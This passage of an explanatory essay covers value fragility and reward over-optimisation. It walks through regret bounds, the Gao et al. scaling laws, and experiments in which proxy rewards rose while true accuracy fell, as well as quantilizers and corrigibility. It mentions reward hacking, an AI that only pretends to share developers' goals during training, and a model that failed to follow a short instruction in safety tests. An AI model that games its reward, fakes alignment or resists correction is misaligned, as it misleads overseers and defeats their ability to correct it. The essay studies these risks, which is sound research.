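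A goal can also include everything people care about but give those things the wrong weights. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It might sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many cheap meals as possible. They prove that for every outcome in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse, some goal of this kind leads to that outcome. In the four-goods example, spending all 100 units on health is such an outcome. A system would choose it if its goal were to maximise the weighted sum of the amounts, with a weight of 1.01 for health and 1 for each of the others. The sum of square roots would then be 10, half the maximum, and the geometric mean would be zero.

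### Small average errors and large losses

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes an error that looks small on tested examples from one known to be small for every available policy. The second kind provably causes only a small loss. If the learned score never differs from the true score by more than $\varepsilon$, the policy that maximises the learned score has a true score at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best available. In the worst case, the learned score is $\varepsilon$ too high for the chosen policy and $\varepsilon$ too low for the best one. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1.

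Training usually limits only the average error, which allows a large error on a rare outcome. Cross and colleagues imagine an AI that controls two railway switches, with four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains collide. A learned goal could match the first three values exactly but give the collision a 1. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and a goal wrong about only one of them could still make the AI choose a crash.

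How low the average error must be depends on how well the training data cover the possible outcomes. Suppose every outcome makes up at least a fraction $q$ of the training pool, and the average error is $e$. The error on any single outcome is then at most $e/q$, so the system's regret is at most $2e/q$. If $q$ is 1%, an average error of 0.001 guarantees a regret of at most 0.2. With a million outcomes, $q$ can be at most one in a million, and the same guarantee requires an average error of at most 0.0000001.

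Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). A sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed average error, some realistic training distributions still permit high regret. Similar problems remain when developers penalise the system for moving away from its original behaviour (regularisation).

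An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what regularisation can do. A model gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and an odd answer 2% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, people would rate the ordinary answers 0.9 and 0.6 and the odd one 0.4. The learned reward is 0.6 times this rating, plus 0.4 if the answer contains an irrelevant cue. Only the odd answer contains the cue, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. This reward correctly ranks 92% of the pairs of different answers that the model produces, but it ranks the worst answer first.

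Regularised training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation.

| Strength of optimisation ($1/\lambda$) | Share of the odd answer | Average reward | Average true rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
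| 50 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Moderate optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from the mediocre answer to the good one. Stronger optimisation does harm, but the average reward keeps rising, so a developer who looks only at the reward won't notice.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels are expensive, so they let a "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised language models against those, and checked the results with the gold model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

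$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original. Measured in bits, the divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the optimised model's outputs in a code designed for the original. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

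More comparisons allow more optimisation, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among answers, $K$ is the KL divergence in natural units, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given request. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

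The proof assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so the learner can infer nothing from a comparison about answers outside it. Real reward models generalise, but the experiments still fitted the predicted pattern. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and picked the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers. The best achievable gold score rose roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in many tests, and nobody has repeated the experiment with human labels.

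Other recent experiments found losses of very different sizes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model against written criteria for medical answers and tested it on a separate set of health questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

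*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a worse failure in a model trained to answer legal questions. The model's accuracy on 320 new questions fell by 43 percentage points, while its answers grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test set, accuracy had already fallen from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, when the KL divergence was only about 0.007. The proxy reward was almost uncorrelated with accuracy during training, so even mild optimisation offered little benefit. Limiting how far a model moves is useful only if pursuing the learned goal also tends to advance the intended one.

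These losses are serious, but they are drops in test scores and don't show that a small error in learned values would destroy most of what people care about. The experiments don't rule that out either, because the systems could only write answers and had little power over the world.

### How likely are the worst errors?

In her 2019 essay *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Katja Grace objected that the fragility argument relies on a few examples in which someone lists values and leaves something out entirely, such as consciousness. The argument also seems to assume that an AI takes over quickly and then keeps its first set of values forever. If people can keep correcting the AI, the outcome depends on how fast they correct it compared with how fast its influence grows.

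Grace compares values to faces. Someone who describes a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but a machine-learning system trained on photographs produces faces that look right most of the time. Learned values might likewise be slightly inaccurate everywhere without missing anything essential.

Critics of this comparison replied that an optimiser doesn't look for a typical example. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image network, they often get meaningless patterns instead of a perfect cat. Another reply was that a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals during training may have goals that are far from theirs.

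Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small error. The original essay, *Value is Fragile*, warns about any future not shaped by goals with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Such a future might be worthless even if a future shaped by slightly flawed human values would be good. Commenters on Grace's essay pointed out that two goals can look similar to people and very different to an AI, or the reverse. Description length has the same problem, because the number of bits needed to correct an error depends on the code used.

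Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic goals exist even under very strict limits on average error, but not that training is likely to produce one. They construct such a goal by adding a narrow spike to the true values at the worst possible state, and they concede that this is not a natural goal to learn. A simplicity prior could make such goals unlikely, but Cross and colleagues note that the probability of any particular goal under that prior depends on the programming language.

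In the railway example with 20 switches, a goal with one exception takes about 20 more bits to describe than the correct goal, because the description must name the setting where the exception applies. A preference for short descriptions therefore makes each such goal about a million times less likely than the correct one. But there are also about a million settings, so the preference does much less to rule out an exception somewhere.

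Most errors that researchers observe are short rules, like the preference for lists or jargon. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, a reward model learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Developers can find such errors more easily than a spike at one setting in a million, because they affect many ordinary answers.

### Ways to need less accuracy

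Marklund and his co-authors also calculated how much information a safe goal needs if an AI pursues it with unlimited skill. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider goals that judge only outcomes. They prove, under certain conditions, that a safe goal must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p} \times D$$

bits of information about what people want. Here $p$ is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. $D$ measures the gap between the lowest acceptable value and the value of pursuing an unrelated goal. If the acceptable value is 0.5, the unrelated goal yields 0.01 and $p$ is one in a billion, $D$ is about 2.3 bits and the goal needs 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. The factor $1/p$ is there because a designer who describes one safe outcome also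 has to provide alternatives in case the agent can't reach it.

The theorem assumes that each outcome's value is independent of the others', much like the moral table with no pattern. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that the bound stays huge because all the outcomes in a group may be unreachable. This seems doubtful for broad groups. If one group contained every future in which people are alive and free, a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them. Then $p$ would be close to 1, and the bound would be only a few bits. The theorem shows how dangerous it would be if values took a long description, but it assumes the lack of pattern that would make the description long.

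Limiting optimisation lowers the requirement. In the same model, Marklund and colleagues prove that a goal with any positive amount of information can improve on the starting level if the designer sufficiently restricts how strongly the agent pursues it. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer might pick at random from the best 1% of the actions it would ordinarily consider. No action then becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, so a disaster with an ordinary probability of one in a million has a probability of at most one in 10,000, but over 10,000 such decisions that could still mean one disaster on average.

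A quantilizer's learned goal can be short because its ordinary behaviour is already mostly acceptable. If that behaviour comes from a language model that imitates people, the model's gigabytes of weights hold most of the information about what to avoid. But the system can't do much that its ordinary behaviour would almost never produce, such as finding a cure no human would have thought of.

People can supply the description in parts if they keep correcting the system. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can give the robot a new goal at regular intervals. Suppose there are four goods, starting at 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, and the robot must leave any good its goal doesn't mention unchanged. People first tell it to improve the balance between the largest and the smallest, and it brings both to 25. They then give it the same goal for the other two, which also reach 25. This is the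 best division under both the sum of square roots and the geometric mean, although neither goal mentioned more than two goods. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method leads to the best possible state under fairly general conditions.

The method requires people to know which goods matter most at the margin, even if they can't describe their values as a whole. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for them to respond, and must not interfere with their corrections. Keeping everything else constant is hard when nobody has a complete list of what that includes. If the robot isn't required to do so and may also waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. In practice, repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before, according to the survey *Reward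 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

A developer could also aim for something simpler than human values. Arbital argues that if values are complex and fragile, an AI needs a way to recover from errors, which has to include a preference for letting people modify it. An AI with this preference is called corrigible. A commenter on Grace's essay suggested that an AI that understood people's wish to stay in control would ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible, so people could correct mistakes later. Another commenter wanted AI systems to resemble personal assistants, who can be helpful without a full account of their employers' values.

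This approach assumes that "accept correction" and "ask before doing anything irreversible" have much shorter descriptions than human values do. That is plausible for a machine that already has the concepts, but following these instructions still requires value judgements. Almost every action changes something permanently, so the AI has to judge which changes people would want to know about. It also has to distinguish real permission from permission it talked someone into giving. A goal with small errors in these distinctions could be fragile too. A short instruction can also fail because the system doesn't follow it, as happened in some of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5.
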